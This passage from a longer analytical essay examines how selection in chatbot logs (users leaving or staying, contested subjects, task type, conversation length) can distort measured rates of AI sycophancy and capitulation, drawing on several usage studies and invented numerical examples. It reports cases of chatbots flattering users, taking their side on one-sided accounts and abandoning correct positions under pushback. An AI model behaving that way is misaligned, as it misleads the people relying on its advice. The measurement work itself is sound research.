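| Users leave once the model yields, and the study compares conversations of equal length | Early and late turns within those conversations | The last turn looks far worse |
| Users leave when the model holds firm | Per-turn rate at early and late turns | Later turns look worse |
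| The study ignores pushback | Conversations that continue and those that end | Continuing ones look worse if objectors tend to stay, better if they tend to leave |
| The study controls for pushback | Later replies after an early capitulation and after a firm reply | Either direction; can also erase a real effect |
| The study keeps only long conversations | Any two causes of length, such as flattery and a complicated task | Opposed if either is enough to keep people writing; unlinked if their effects multiply |

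## Do dissatisfied users stay and argue, or leave?

A user who is unhappy with a chatbot's answer can object, which lengthens the conversation, or leave, which ends it. Whether disputes are common or rare in long conversations depends on which reaction is more frequent.

Some dissatisfied users carry on without mentioning the problem, or open a new chat and ask again. Objections are the easiest reaction to study because they appear in the transcript, so most of the evidence is about people who stayed.

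### Are conversations with complaints longer?

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) examines the feedback that users give a chatbot without being asked. One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, leaving out any that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223, 77 contained feedback, for a total of 101 cases. Users repeated or reworded their request in 37 cases and asked for something the reply should have included in 24. They told the model it was wrong in 31 cases, and in 18 of these they also explained how to correct the mistake. Only nine cases were positive.

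The researchers then used a language model to search all 334,319 conversations with at least two turns. It found feedback in 115,312, just over a third. Conversations with feedback average 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for the whole dataset.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that a conversation with feedback must have at least two turns, and that two thirds of the conversations in the dataset have only one. Comparing conversations with feedback to the overall average therefore doesn't by itself show that complaining keeps people writing. Leaving out the single-turn conversations raises that average from 2 turns to about 4.

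Much of the remaining gap could arise because longer conversations have more chances for feedback, just as they have more chances for capitulation. Suppose half of all multi-turn conversations have two turns and half have six, each message after the first has a 15% chance of containing feedback, and giving feedback has no effect on whether the user continues. Then 35% of the multi-turn conversations would contain feedback, which is about the real share, and those conversations would average 5.2 turns.

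Errors in the automatic search would add to the effect. The language model flagged 134 passages in the hand-checked conversations, but only 58 were correct. In one false alarm, a user had asked how the chatbot worked and then asked whether they could build it on their own computer. If such mistakes can happen in any message, long conversations will contain more of them.

The average comment comes at turn 3.1, which suggests that people often write again after complaining. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues do not compare people who complained with those who reached the third turn without complaining, who may have been just as likely to continue.

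### Why nearly every late message can count as feedback

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same five categories but labeled every user message after the first in 75 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. They later dropped one LMSYS conversation because of a labeling error. The table shows how many messages at each turn contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

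| Turn | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| 3 | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| 4 | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| 5 or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

The LMSYS conversations are the ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so the rate at turn five doesn't show that almost all chatbot users still writing by then are finding fault with the previous reply. Only 32 of the 74 conversations have a third turn. The other 42 ended at turn two, so their feedback can only be in the second message. If the two research teams agreed on their labels, these short conversations account for 42 of the 43 cases at turn two, and the 58% mostly measures how many of the chosen conversations were short.

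The WildChat sample is random but contains only 34 conversations. Liu and colleagues chose that size so that the two collections would each supply roughly 200 cases of feedback. All 34 have a second turn, although most WildChat conversations do not. The 86 messages from turn five onwards come from at most 29 conversations, and a few very long conversations may account for most of those messages.

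The categories also raise the figures because they include what many people would call ordinary requests for more. Liu and colleagues' first example of feedback is a user asking the chatbot to label an axis on a chart. In another example, a user praises an answer and asks the model to continue from step 17, and the researchers count the request to continue as negative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues concede that asking for missing information falls somewhere between praise and complaint, since it implies that the reply was on the right track. In their hand count, the closest match to pushback is the 31 cases in which the user told the model it was wrong, less than a third of the total.

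The negative feedback also doesn't come mainly from people trying to get past a refusal. In samples of about 1,000 replies each, Liu and colleagues found that under 3% were refusals, and that refusals were about as common before negative feedback as before other messages. Positive feedback isn't a reliable sign of satisfaction either. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the users who praised a reply were trying to get the model to do something harmful and wanted it to keep going.

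These studies show that people who continue a conversation often want something changed. To find out whether dissatisfaction made them continue, we would also need to know how many equally dissatisfied people left.

### Does one misunderstanding lead to another?

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied how people and chatbots establish that they have understood each other in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. Their data came from WildChat, with one English conversation per user, and from Bing Chat. A language model labeled each message by what it did in the conversation. One group of labels covers attempts to deal with a misunderstanding, such as when the user corrects the chatbot ("I meant do it in JavaScript"), rewords the request, or starts again.

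The baseline chance that a user's message is an attempt to deal with a misunderstanding is 12% in WildChat and 8% in Bing Chat. If the user's previous message was also such an attempt, the chance rises to 30% and 32%, respectively. Misunderstandings are therefore concentrated in certain conversations, and if users persist in those conversations, the later turns will contain many of them.

Shaikh and colleagues describe these failures as compounding, but the same figures could arise if some requests were harder than others. Suppose that each message has a 40% chance of being a correction in 20% of conversations, and a 5% chance in the other 80%. The overall rate is 12%, but the rate immediately after a correction is 28%. No misunderstanding has caused another; the rate is higher because most corrections come from the difficult conversations. Successes also cluster in WildChat, where the chance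 that a message builds on the previous reply rises from 32% to 47% if the message before it did so as well.

There is some direct evidence that the request matters. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict what kind of message a user would send next, without giving it the chatbot's reply. It scored 0.61 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. So the opening request gives some warning of trouble, as when someone pastes in code without saying what they want done with it. The score is low enough that the reply could matter a good deal too.

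The 30% is also based only on users who wrote again, so it leaves out those who gave up after their first correction failed. If many users gave up, the chance that trouble continues after a failed correction is higher than the published figure.

Other users start a new conversation and try the same task again. Among WildChat users with more than one conversation, 10.7% of sessions began with a correction or rewording of a request from the previous half hour. Restarting splits one exchange into two. It also puts the objection in the first turn of the new conversation, so anyone who looks for pushback only from the second turn on will miss it.

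Chatbots seldom ask users what they meant. Shaikh and colleagues classed about 2% of the models' messages as attempts to clarify, compared with 6% of the users' messages. So a misunderstanding usually appears in the log only if the user points it out.

### How often do failures pass without comment?

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count the chatbot failures that users do not react to. They drew 100,000 English conversations at random from WildChat, after removing immediate refusals and explicit or adversarial requests. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether each conversation had gone wrong. They call a failure *visible* if the user reacts to it, for instance by correcting the chatbot or repeating the request, and *invisible* otherwise.

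Opus found a failure in 62,557 conversations. Of these, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones and 9% had both. The most common pattern was the *walkaway*, in which the user's need is not met and they stop writing without saying so. Other researchers call this abandonment. The walkaway label applies to over 65% of the multi-turn cases and can overlap with other kinds of failure.

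The 79% figure has the opposite flaw to the 5.5 turns. In this sample, 63% of the conversations have only one user message, so any failure in them is invisible, however angry the user was. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at multi-turn conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. That figure is more useful for describing users who stayed and had a chance to object.

Users may also be content after an invisible failure. Potts and Sudhof's second and third most common patterns are a plausible answer to the wrong question and a confident wrong answer that the user believes. We can learn a good deal from these cases about the harm chatbots can do, but little about whether dissatisfaction shortens conversations.

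The walkaway comes closer to silent dissatisfaction, but it is hard to identify. When Opus and a second model, GPT-5.4, read the transcripts themselves, they agreed only 49% of the time on whether a walkaway had occurred. That is very weak agreement after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The percentage rose to 91 when both models worked instead from the same short list of signals, such as whether the user had corrected the chatbot. The list evidently helped them apply the definition in the same way, but neither model could confirm that a user had given up, because nobody had asked the users.

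Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which human annotators found 48 errors but only 11 cases of negative feedback. Users evidently let many mistakes pass, whether because they missed them or didn't think a correction was worth the effort.

The rates may have changed since the WildChat conversations took place. Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 single-turn requests, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% with the original replies to under 10%. They stress that most of the remaining failures are still invisible, but that is to be expected, since no user saw the new replies. With fewer bad answers, fewer people have a reason to complain or leave, so this source of selection may be weaker in current logs than in WildChat.

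### Why an ending is ambiguous

Suppose two people ask a chatbot why their boiler keeps losing pressure and get the same explanation. One fixes the boiler, while the other cannot follow the instructions and rings a plumber. Both close the window after one turn, so their logs are identical.

An annotator can judge whether the explanation was right, but that doesn't show whether the user left satisfied. This is a particular problem in research on capitulation, because a user who objects and then leaves when the model keeps its answer may have been convinced or may have given up in frustration. Counting every quiet ending as a success would overlook the users who left because the chatbot would not agree with them.

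The ambiguity can reverse the conclusion about selection. Suppose 1,000 people receive a first reply. As in the first WildChat release, 410 of them write again, and 49 of those (about 12%) complain. The log doesn't show how many of the 590 who left were unhappy. The table gives two possibilities, assuming for now that every unhappy user who stays complains.

| | If 80 of the 1,000 were unhappy | If 400 were unhappy |
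|---|---|---|
| Unhappy users who wrote again | 49 of 80 (61%) | 49 of 400 (12%) |
| Contented users who wrote again | 361 of 920 (39%) | 361 of 600 (60%) |

Unhappy users are more likely than contented ones to continue in the first case and much less likely to in the second, but both cases would produce exactly the same log. The two groups would be equally likely to continue if there were about 120 unhappy users, because unhappy users would then make up the same share of everyone who received a reply as of those who wrote again. A study that counts complaints measures only their share of those who wrote again.

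### What users thought but did not write

Researchers can get around this problem by asking people what they thought of each reply, as Jin and colleagues did with the private notes in ThoughtTrace. About 72% of the reactions were approving and 3% were partly approving. The rest criticised the content of the reply (12%), its presentation (6%) or its scope (6%).

The notes contain about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction and the participants' messages contain 450, so participants did not tell the chatbot about more than half of the cases. One participant, who wanted to learn to play classical music and jazz, noted privately that a reply had too many bullet points, but their next message was about the music and did not mention the bullet points.

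This third reaction, carrying on regardless, seems to have been the usual one. Whether or not ThoughtTrace participants liked a reply, their next message generally extended the same task. Only 2.9% of user messages, or about 4% excluding opening messages, were second attempts at a task or revisions of it. Liu and colleagues' figures of 80% and more are higher partly because the definitions differ. A request to add prices to a travel plan could count as negative feedback in their scheme and as an extension of the task in ThoughtTrace.

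If dissatisfaction strongly encouraged these participants to leave, critical notes should tend to come near the end of conversations. If it made them stay and argue, more messages should follow those notes. Jin and colleagues found no clear relationship between the type of reaction and either conversation length or the number of messages that followed. Slightly fewer messages followed approving notes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

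Approval did become more common as conversations went on, rising from 67% of reactions in the early stages to 79% in the late ones. Jin and colleagues think that users and chatbots were gradually working towards acceptable answers. Two kinds of selection could contribute to the same rise:

- Unhappy participants may have stopped sooner, leaving the contented ones to write the late notes.
- Participants may have stopped once they received a reply they liked, so that the final reply in a conversation was usually a good one. This resembles the earlier example in which users left as soon as the model yielded.

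The second possibility would produce a rise even if reply quality never changed. None of these explanations requires the chatbot to have become more sycophantic.

The published data would allow another test of whether dissatisfaction shortens conversations. Each participant talked to one of 20 models without knowing which, and approval ranged from about 55% of reactions for the least popular model to over 80% for the most popular. If it does, conversations with the less popular models should be shorter. The comparison would have to account for how quickly each model replied, since fewer turns fit into ten minutes when the model is slow.

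### Do the paid tasks weaken the comparison?

The conditions of the paid study considerably weaken its evidence about whether dissatisfied users stay or leave. Participants could end a task early, but someone who had agreed to spend twenty minutes on a paid study was less likely to give up after one bad answer than someone looking up a recipe. Many participants probably made up their tasks for the study, so a poor answer may not have mattered much to them.

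ThoughtTrace participants could also open a new chat, but hardly any can have done so in the middle of a task, because the 1,058 participants produced only 2,155 conversations, or 2.04 each, for two tasks. In WildChat, by contrast, more than a tenth of returning users' sessions were new attempts at a recent request. The lack of a link between dissatisfaction and conversation length in ThoughtTrace is therefore weak evidence about people who can leave whenever they like.

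Asking for notes may also have changed the reactions. Participants were told that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their thoughts, which could have encouraged them to find faults they would otherwise have ignored. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have adopted clearer or more extreme opinions because these are easier to write down. Some of the 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction may be minor complaints that would not have affected whether anyone continued.

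The gap between notes and messages is harder to dismiss, because even people whom the researchers had asked to think about their reactions kept many of them from the chatbot. Language models were also poor at guessing those reactions. Potts and Sudhof gave two annotator models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the conversation and the user's next message, and the models' guesses scored about 2.4 out of 5 for similarity to the participant's note. Reproducing a note is harder than judging whether somebody was pleased, so these scores do not prove that automatic satisfaction labels are wrong. But an annotator looking for walkaways has to judge the end of a conversation, where there is no next message to help.

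### Which way does the selection run?

Combining the ThoughtTrace figures with the earlier example of 1,000 users gives a rough idea of how closely balanced staying and leaving might be. If 49 of the 410 returning users complain, and dissatisfaction is 2.2 times as common as complaints, then about 110 of the 410 are unhappy. If a third of all 1,000 disliked the first reply, similar to the share of early reactions in ThoughtTrace that were not fully approving, unhappy users would write again less often than contented ones (33% compared with 45%). If only a fifth disliked it, unhappy users would write again more often (55% compared with 38%).

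These numbers come from different people, models and definitions of dissatisfaction, so we can't tell from them which case is closer to the truth. They do show that the direction of selection after the first reply depends on how many people disliked it, which neither WildChat nor LMSYS-Chat-1M records. For quick questions to a free chatbot, leaving after a bad answer seems more likely than arguing, because trying a search engine takes less effort. But this is a guess, and none of these studies measured it.

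The evidence that dissatisfied users stay is stronger once a conversation has a second turn. Corrections tend to occur close together, and the average complaint comes well before the average conversation with complaints ends. Long conversations therefore probably contain a disproportionate number of disputes, at least where users need a working result and can tell when they don't have one. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were especially associated with software development, where people can run the code. In logs of this kind of work, selection alone could make a model seem to give in to users more often at later turns.

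A customer who gets a bad answer from a support chatbot about a missing bank card still needs the card, but may be able to ask for a human. Shaikh and colleagues describe earlier work on automated phone lines, in which researchers predicted when a call was going wrong so that the system could transfer the caller before they hung up or pressed keys to reach a person. How long an unhappy customer stays with a support chatbot may therefore depend as much on how easy it is to reach a human as on what the chatbot says. Two companies using the same model could see opposite relationships between conversation length and dissatisfaction if one displays a "speak to an agent" button and the other hides it.

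## Do contested topics produce longer conversations?

People may object to a chatbot's reply because its code will not run or because they disagree with it, and some subjects produce more disagreement than others. If conversations about politics, religion or a failing marriage tend to turn into arguments, and arguments run long, then many of the longest conversations in a chat log would be about these subjects. The subject would then confound the link between length and capitulation.

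There is good evidence that sycophancy varies with the subject. The evidence on length is weaker and mostly concerns politics.

### Is there more politics in long conversations?

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used language models to label user messages in 4.3 million conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat. The broad definition of politics covers elections, courts, war, immigration, taxes and requests for help with a government form. The table gives the share of conversations with some political content.

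| Collection | All conversations | One turn | Eleven or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, larger release | 3.3% | 2.6% | 12.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.9% | 2.9% | 14.3% |
| ShareChat | 18.7% | 16.3% | 28.7% |

The share also rises steadily at the lengths in between, and political conversations are longer on average than others in all three collections. This seems to support the assumption that contested subjects keep people writing.

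However, Zu counts a conversation as political if even one user message is, so longer conversations have more chances to qualify. If every message in WildChat independently had a 2.6% chance of being political, 25% of eleven-turn conversations would count as political, about twice the share that Zu found. The real share is lower because political messages cluster. Someone who asks about tax law is likely to keep asking about it, while someone debugging a program may never mention politics. But the calculation shows that the increase could easily arise even if politics didn't keep anyone in a conversation. Some users may have reached turn nine for another reason and only then asked about an election.

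Mistaken labels accumulate in the same way. In a sample of 3,000 messages that people also labeled, 23% of those the language model had labeled political were not. WildChat's automated traffic may widen the gap further, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, since the increase in LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as steep.

A fairer test would label each conversation by its opening message and compare how long the political and non-political ones last. Without that, the best available figures suggest that political conversations are often short. About 67% of all LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations have one turn, which, combined with the shares in the table, implies that about half of the political ones do too. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition that excludes passing mentions of politics. It identifies 1,493 political conversations among 42,300 from WildChat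 users in the United States, and 474 of the political ones (32%) have more than three turns. Whether that share is unusual depends on how many of the other 40,807 conversations were that long.

### Most political conversations are not arguments

Political conversations may run long because people are using the chatbot to work through a task. Zu points out that a factual question often needs only one reply, while revising an appeal against an official decision or making sense of a policy takes several. In 64.7% of political messages, the user wants information or an explanation. Users ask for help with writing in another 13.0%, and in 11.8% they ask the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Only 9.4% of the messages consist of opinion or argument.

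Users also seldom express a political position of their own. They do so in 8.2% of the political conversations in WildChat and 10.6% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The share is 27.8% in ShareChat, probably because people like to publish conversations in which they stated their position.

These figures give a rough idea of how many long WildChat conversations could involve political argument. If 12.4% of conversations with eleven or more turns touch on politics, and users state a position in 8.2% of those, then about 1% of long conversations contain a political opinion. Zu notes that conversations in which users take a position are longer than others, so the true figure is probably higher. But even if users stated positions three times as often in long political conversations, only about 3% of all long conversations would contain a political opinion.

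Long conversations may still contain many disputes. A user can argue with a chatbot about a recipe, or complain that its summary of a court ruling is biased without taking a political position. Zu did not label objections or the chatbot's replies, so we can't tell from the study how often either kind of dispute occurs.

The 2024 American presidential election offers a weak test of whether opinionated conversations run longer. When the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner on 6 November, the share of American users' political conversations in which the user stated a position jumped by 8.5 percentage points, but conversation length did not jump. Zu checked length only to make sure that the mix of conversations had not changed. If the check covered all American conversations, most were not about politics, so even a large change in the length of the political ones would barely have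 moved the average.

### Can a chatbot take the user's side in a short conversation?

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, looked for political sycophancy in about 838,000 English-language WildChat conversations. They found that most political conversations there are brief, often a single question and answer. Their main experiment used simulated users who stopped once they had won the argument or given up on it, so its conversation lengths are weak evidence of how long real users talk.

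Researchers could not simply compare how ChatGPT treats conservatives and liberals, because users hardly ever say which they are. A search of several hundred thousand conversations found 3 users who identified themselves as conservative and 39 as liberal. People can argue about politics without saying which side they are on, but these numbers are small for a collection that supposedly contains many political disputes.

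Bisbee and colleagues therefore looked at word choice. They compiled 60 pairs of terms that American conservatives and liberals use for the same thing, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". A user who uses only conservative terms scores +1, and one who uses only liberal terms scores −1. The researchers scored ChatGPT's replies in the same conversation the same way. They left out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective, since following such an instruction is not sycophancy.

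Across 7,674 conversations, a one-point increase in the user's score is associated with a 0.32-point increase in ChatGPT's score. Controlling for the topic, the user's country and the version of ChatGPT barely changes this figure. It rises to 0.42 when comparing different conversations by the same user, which rules out one kind of selection. If the link existed only because certain people both use partisan words and ask for things that produce partisan replies, it should weaken or disappear within one person's conversations.

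Most political conversations in the collection are brief, so if ChatGPT follows the user's wording there, it evidently does not need a long argument to start. A study of political sycophancy that looked only at conversations of ten turns or more would probably miss most such cases.

However, a chatbot can use a user's wording without giving in to their opinion. A summary of an article about "voter fraud", for example, will probably contain that phrase. The scores also cover whole conversations, so in longer ones the user may have picked up the chatbot's terms instead. Bisbee and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result, partly because many repeat users switched between conservative and liberal wording from one conversation to the next. They suspect that these users were testing the chatbot. If so, even a heated political exchange in WildChat may not be a sincere disagreement.

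### Where do people push back, and where does the model flatter them?

The largest study to report both pushback and sycophancy by subject is *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Researchers drew a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, then filtered for unique users, which kept heavy users from dominating the results. In about 38,000 of the roughly 639,000 remaining conversations, people asked for personal guidance on what they should do in their own lives. Of these requests, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

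Another Claude model graded the conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships accounted for the most cases, about a third of the total by these figures.

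People also pushed back more often in conversations about relationships, doing so in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Across domains, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic says both patterns stood out when it looked for the cause of the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations.

The extra pushback can explain very little of that rate. Suppose that a conversation's risk of sycophancy depended only on whether the user pushed back. If a share *p* of users did so, the expected rate would be

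rate = *p* × 18% + (1 − *p*) × 9%

| | Relationships | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with pushback | 21% | 15% |
| Sycophancy expected from pushback alone | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Sycophancy observed | 25% | about 7% |

The last figure follows from the overall rate of 9%, since relationships make up 12% of the conversations. The observed rates in the two columns differ by about 18 percentage points, and the difference in pushback accounts for about half a point. Even if every user who asked about a relationship had pushed back, the expected rate would be only 18%. So the subject affects the rate well beyond its effect on how often users push back.

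The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. If about 16% of all guidance conversations contain pushback, rates of 18% and 9% should average 10.4%, not the 9% that Anthropic reports. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even 17.5% and 8.5% would average 9.9%. The 15% may be a simple average of the other domains' rates that counts small and large domains equally, or the figures may describe different groups of conversations. Either way, the discrepancy is far too small to explain a gap of 18 points.

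Anthropic's examples suggest why a conversation's topic matters. Claude sometimes agreed outright that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and sometimes helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. This can happen without the user objecting to anything. If a user describes an argument with their partner, is told that the partner is "definitely gaslighting" them and then leaves, the conversation is sycophantic but only one turn long. On spirituality, graders may also find it hard to distinguish respect for a belief from excessive agreement with it, which could explain part of the 38%.

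A sycophantic first reply may prevent an argument, because it gives users little to push back against and less reason to stay and argue. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), outside researchers used the company's analysis software to study Claude conversations. In early results from a University of Oxford group, based on about 250,000 conversations, user pushback was correlated with Claude refusing or disagreeing. If sycophancy does prevent arguments, a contested topic could produce both short, sycophantic conversations and long, quarrelsome ones, a split that the average length would not show.

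### Does pushback double the risk, or do both take time?

The 18% and 9% figures don't establish that objecting to Claude makes it more sycophantic, because the study doesn't report which came first. Anthropic thinks objections have this effect because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic, and hears only one side of the story. That is plausible, but Claude may have flattered the user in its first reply, and the user may have objected to something else three turns later. Some users may have pushed back because they found the flattery annoying.

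Part of the difference also comes from the grading. One criterion is whether Claude kept its position when challenged, which it can fail only if someone challenges it, so a conversation with pushback has one more way to count as sycophantic. Some of what Anthropic calls pushback, such as a flood of one-sided detail, may also give the model a good reason to change its advice.

Length could produce the same pattern even if pushback had no effect. Suppose that 70% of guidance conversations have two turns and 30% have ten. Suppose also that users object in 5.5% of their messages after the first, and that the model is sycophantic in 2.5% of its replies, whether or not the user has objected. Pushback would then appear in 16% of conversations. The model would be sycophantic at least once in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

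These invented numbers match the published ones, even though pushback never changes the model's behaviour in this example. Most of the conversations with pushback are long, and a long conversation gives the model more chances to be sycophantic. Anthropic gives no figures by length, so we can't tell how much of the real difference comes from conversation length.

Length is a less convincing explanation for the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. In the same example, the share of ten-turn conversations would have to rise from 28% to 45% to raise pushback from 15% to 21%. That would raise the sycophancy rate from about 10% to 13%, about half the 25% that Anthropic observed. If every conversation about a relationship lasted ten turns, sycophancy would appear in 22% of them, but pushback would appear in 40%, nearly twice the actual 21%. Relationship conversations may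 well be longer than others, but the subject probably also makes each reply more likely to be sycophantic.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) provides a little evidence about the mood of long personal conversations. The study covered coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice in conversations with at least six user messages. A language model compared the tone of the first three user messages with that of the last three. The most common result was no change, and the conversations typically ended slightly more positively than they began, which we would not expect if most of them were escalating quarrels. But people whose mood soured may have left before their sixth message, and people can disagree politely. The study recorded pushback only by Claude against the user.

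### What would a direct comparison need?

None of these studies reports subject, pushback and length together. Zu covers subject and length but not pushback. Anthropic's guidance study covers subject, pushback and sycophancy but gives no turn counts. Bisbee and colleagues do not break down their wording results by length.

The missing comparison looks technically possible. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes software that can put a fixed set of questions about each conversation to Claude, such as what task the user is working on or whether somebody pushes back. It can also count the user's messages without relying on a model's judgment. To be useful for studying selection, a table built from such data would need:

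- the subject of the opening message, because the model's replies can influence what people talk about later;
- the turn at which each objection and each sycophantic reply occurs, so that readers can see which came first;
- the number of conversations on each subject that reach each turn, including those in which nobody objects;
- labels for pushback and sycophancy that people have checked by hand.

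The last requirement is hard to meet. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to describe groups of conversations too negatively, and may call ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". The software's published accuracy figures measure how well it identifies a conversation's subject, not how well it judges the model's behaviour. About 10% of conversations on Claude's website also cover more than one subject, and the longest ones have the most opportunity to change subject.

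Even a million conversations could include too few long, contested ones to measure sycophancy precisely. Of the roughly 38,000 guidance conversations, about 4,500 concern relationships. If 3.7% of those went past ten turns, as in the first WildChat release, there would be about 170 long conversations. At a pushback rate of 21%, only about 35 of them would contain an objection. In a group that small, a sycophancy rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Oversampling long conversations would help, provided that the researchers then weighted each group by its real share of the traffic.

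## Which tasks and which users produce long conversations?

Two chatbot conversations about the same subject can differ greatly in length because one task is bigger than the other. Someone who asks what capital gains tax is may need only one reply, while someone who wants help with the tax form has to supply figures, read the result, notice that it leaves out the flat they sold, and write again.

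Debugging takes many turns when the user has to run the code and report what happened. Revising a text takes several because people often find out what they want by reading a draft they don't like. Tutoring also takes several, since the tutor has to wait for the pupil's answer before choosing the next question. Role-play and companionship have no natural end because the user wants the conversation itself.

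In ThoughtTrace, the paid study with private notes, Jin and colleagues found that 57.0% of user messages extended the previous task and 12.5% started a new one. Excluding opening messages, about three quarters were extensions, and that share grew as conversations went on. These participants usually kept writing because they had more to do, although the ten-minute tasks encouraged that.

### How long do different tasks run?

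The available figures come from separate studies of different products. For programming, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, programs such as Claude Code that edit files and run commands themselves. The September 2026 release holds about 229,000 user prompts in almost 18,000 sessions, or roughly 13 per session. It omits an unknown number of failed sessions, because a session's logs become public only if the developer keeps some of the work. Nobody knows whether these abandoned sessions were short or long.

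Writing can take just as many turns. The June 2026 report of the Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, found that conversations producing a blog post or article had a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in ordinary chat and in Cowork, a version of Claude for longer tasks (Anthropic, 2026). In Claude Code, the median was a single prompt, even though the requests were similar. So the number of turns depends on both the task and how much the software does between messages. As people move to products that work for longer on their own, conversations may have fewer turns while the tasks stay the same.

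The same report matched work conversations to the occupations in which people usually do such tasks. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those matched to the worst-paid third. Anthropic also measured the amount of text processed and generated. A typical explanation used about a fifth as much text as the median work conversation, and building an app used more than three times as much.

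Emotional conversations vary more in length. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), participants designed their own chatbot characters and exchanged 1,541 rounds of messages with them in 178 sessions, about nine rounds per session. The sessions lasted 4 to 37 minutes. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyses 47 conversations donated by users of the companion app Replika. Their median length is 30 turns and their mean is 564, or half as many rounds if each message counts as a turn. The sample excludes very short transcripts and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

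Companionship does not always produce longer conversations, however. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied the full ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users and labeled each turn by whether the user treated ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. Companion conversations were shorter than the others at first and did not reach a similar length until mid-2025. An app built for companionship probably attracts people who want long conversations, while ChatGPT users may chat for a few minutes between other tasks.

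| Task and product | Length in turns |
|---|---|
| Programming with a coding agent (Baumann and colleagues) | mean about 13 |
| Blog posts in Claude chat and Cowork (Anthropic) | median 13 |
| Blog posts in Claude Code (Anthropic) | median 1 |
| Emotional support from a customised chatbot (*Customizing Emotional Support*) | mean about 9 |
| Companionship on Replika (*When Chatbots Accommodate*) | median 30, mean 564 |
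| All tasks, regular ChatGPT users (Karnam and colleagues) | mean 6.0 |

Larger usage studies mostly describe how often people bring each kind of task. According to Karnam and colleagues, OpenAI found that most ChatGPT use was for practical guidance, information seeking and writing, and Microsoft found chatbots most applicable to office work, mathematics and jobs that centre on communication. To know what long conversations are about, we would also need to know how long conversations about each kind of task last.

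*How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional or personal, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. If 3.7% of Claude conversations went past ten turns, as in the first WildChat release, companionship and role-play could account for at most about 14% of those, even if every such conversation ran that long. They could still make up most of a much rarer group, such as conversations of more than a hundred turns.

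### Which tasks give the model a position to abandon?

Researchers can easily score a dispute about the boiling point of ethanol for capitulation, because the model has stated a position and they can look up who was right. When a user asks for a sadder ending to a story, the model has no position to defend and is only doing what the user asked, so twenty rounds of such changes may contain nothing to score. Criticism is an exception, because the model capitulates if it says the ending doesn't work and then calls it brilliant after the author protests.

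Role-play is even harder to classify. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) describes a conversation in which the user plays an authoritative parent and the chatbot plays a rebellious child. If the child eventually obeys, only the character has given in, but an automatic classifier could easily count this as the model abandoning its own view.

Users object often in coding sessions, but the agent probably capitulates rarely. Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of prompts, so a session of 13 prompts would contain about six cases. Their definition covers corrections, rejections, reports that something is broken, and changes of mind, such as telling the agent to drop one approach and try another. A failed test is a good reason for an agent to change its code, and developers are entitled to reject working code for their own projects. Capitulation would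 be narrower, such as when an agent correctly warns of a security hole and then withdraws the warning because the developer finds it annoying.

The 46% is also uncertain because a small language model assigned the labels. When it only had to distinguish pushback from everything else, it matched the human labels in 79% of test cases, while two people labeling independently agreed in 94%.

A study that counts every changed answer as a capitulation will find many in long coding sessions, but most of them will be the agent revising its work as the task requires.

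### Do skilled users have longer and more troubled conversations?

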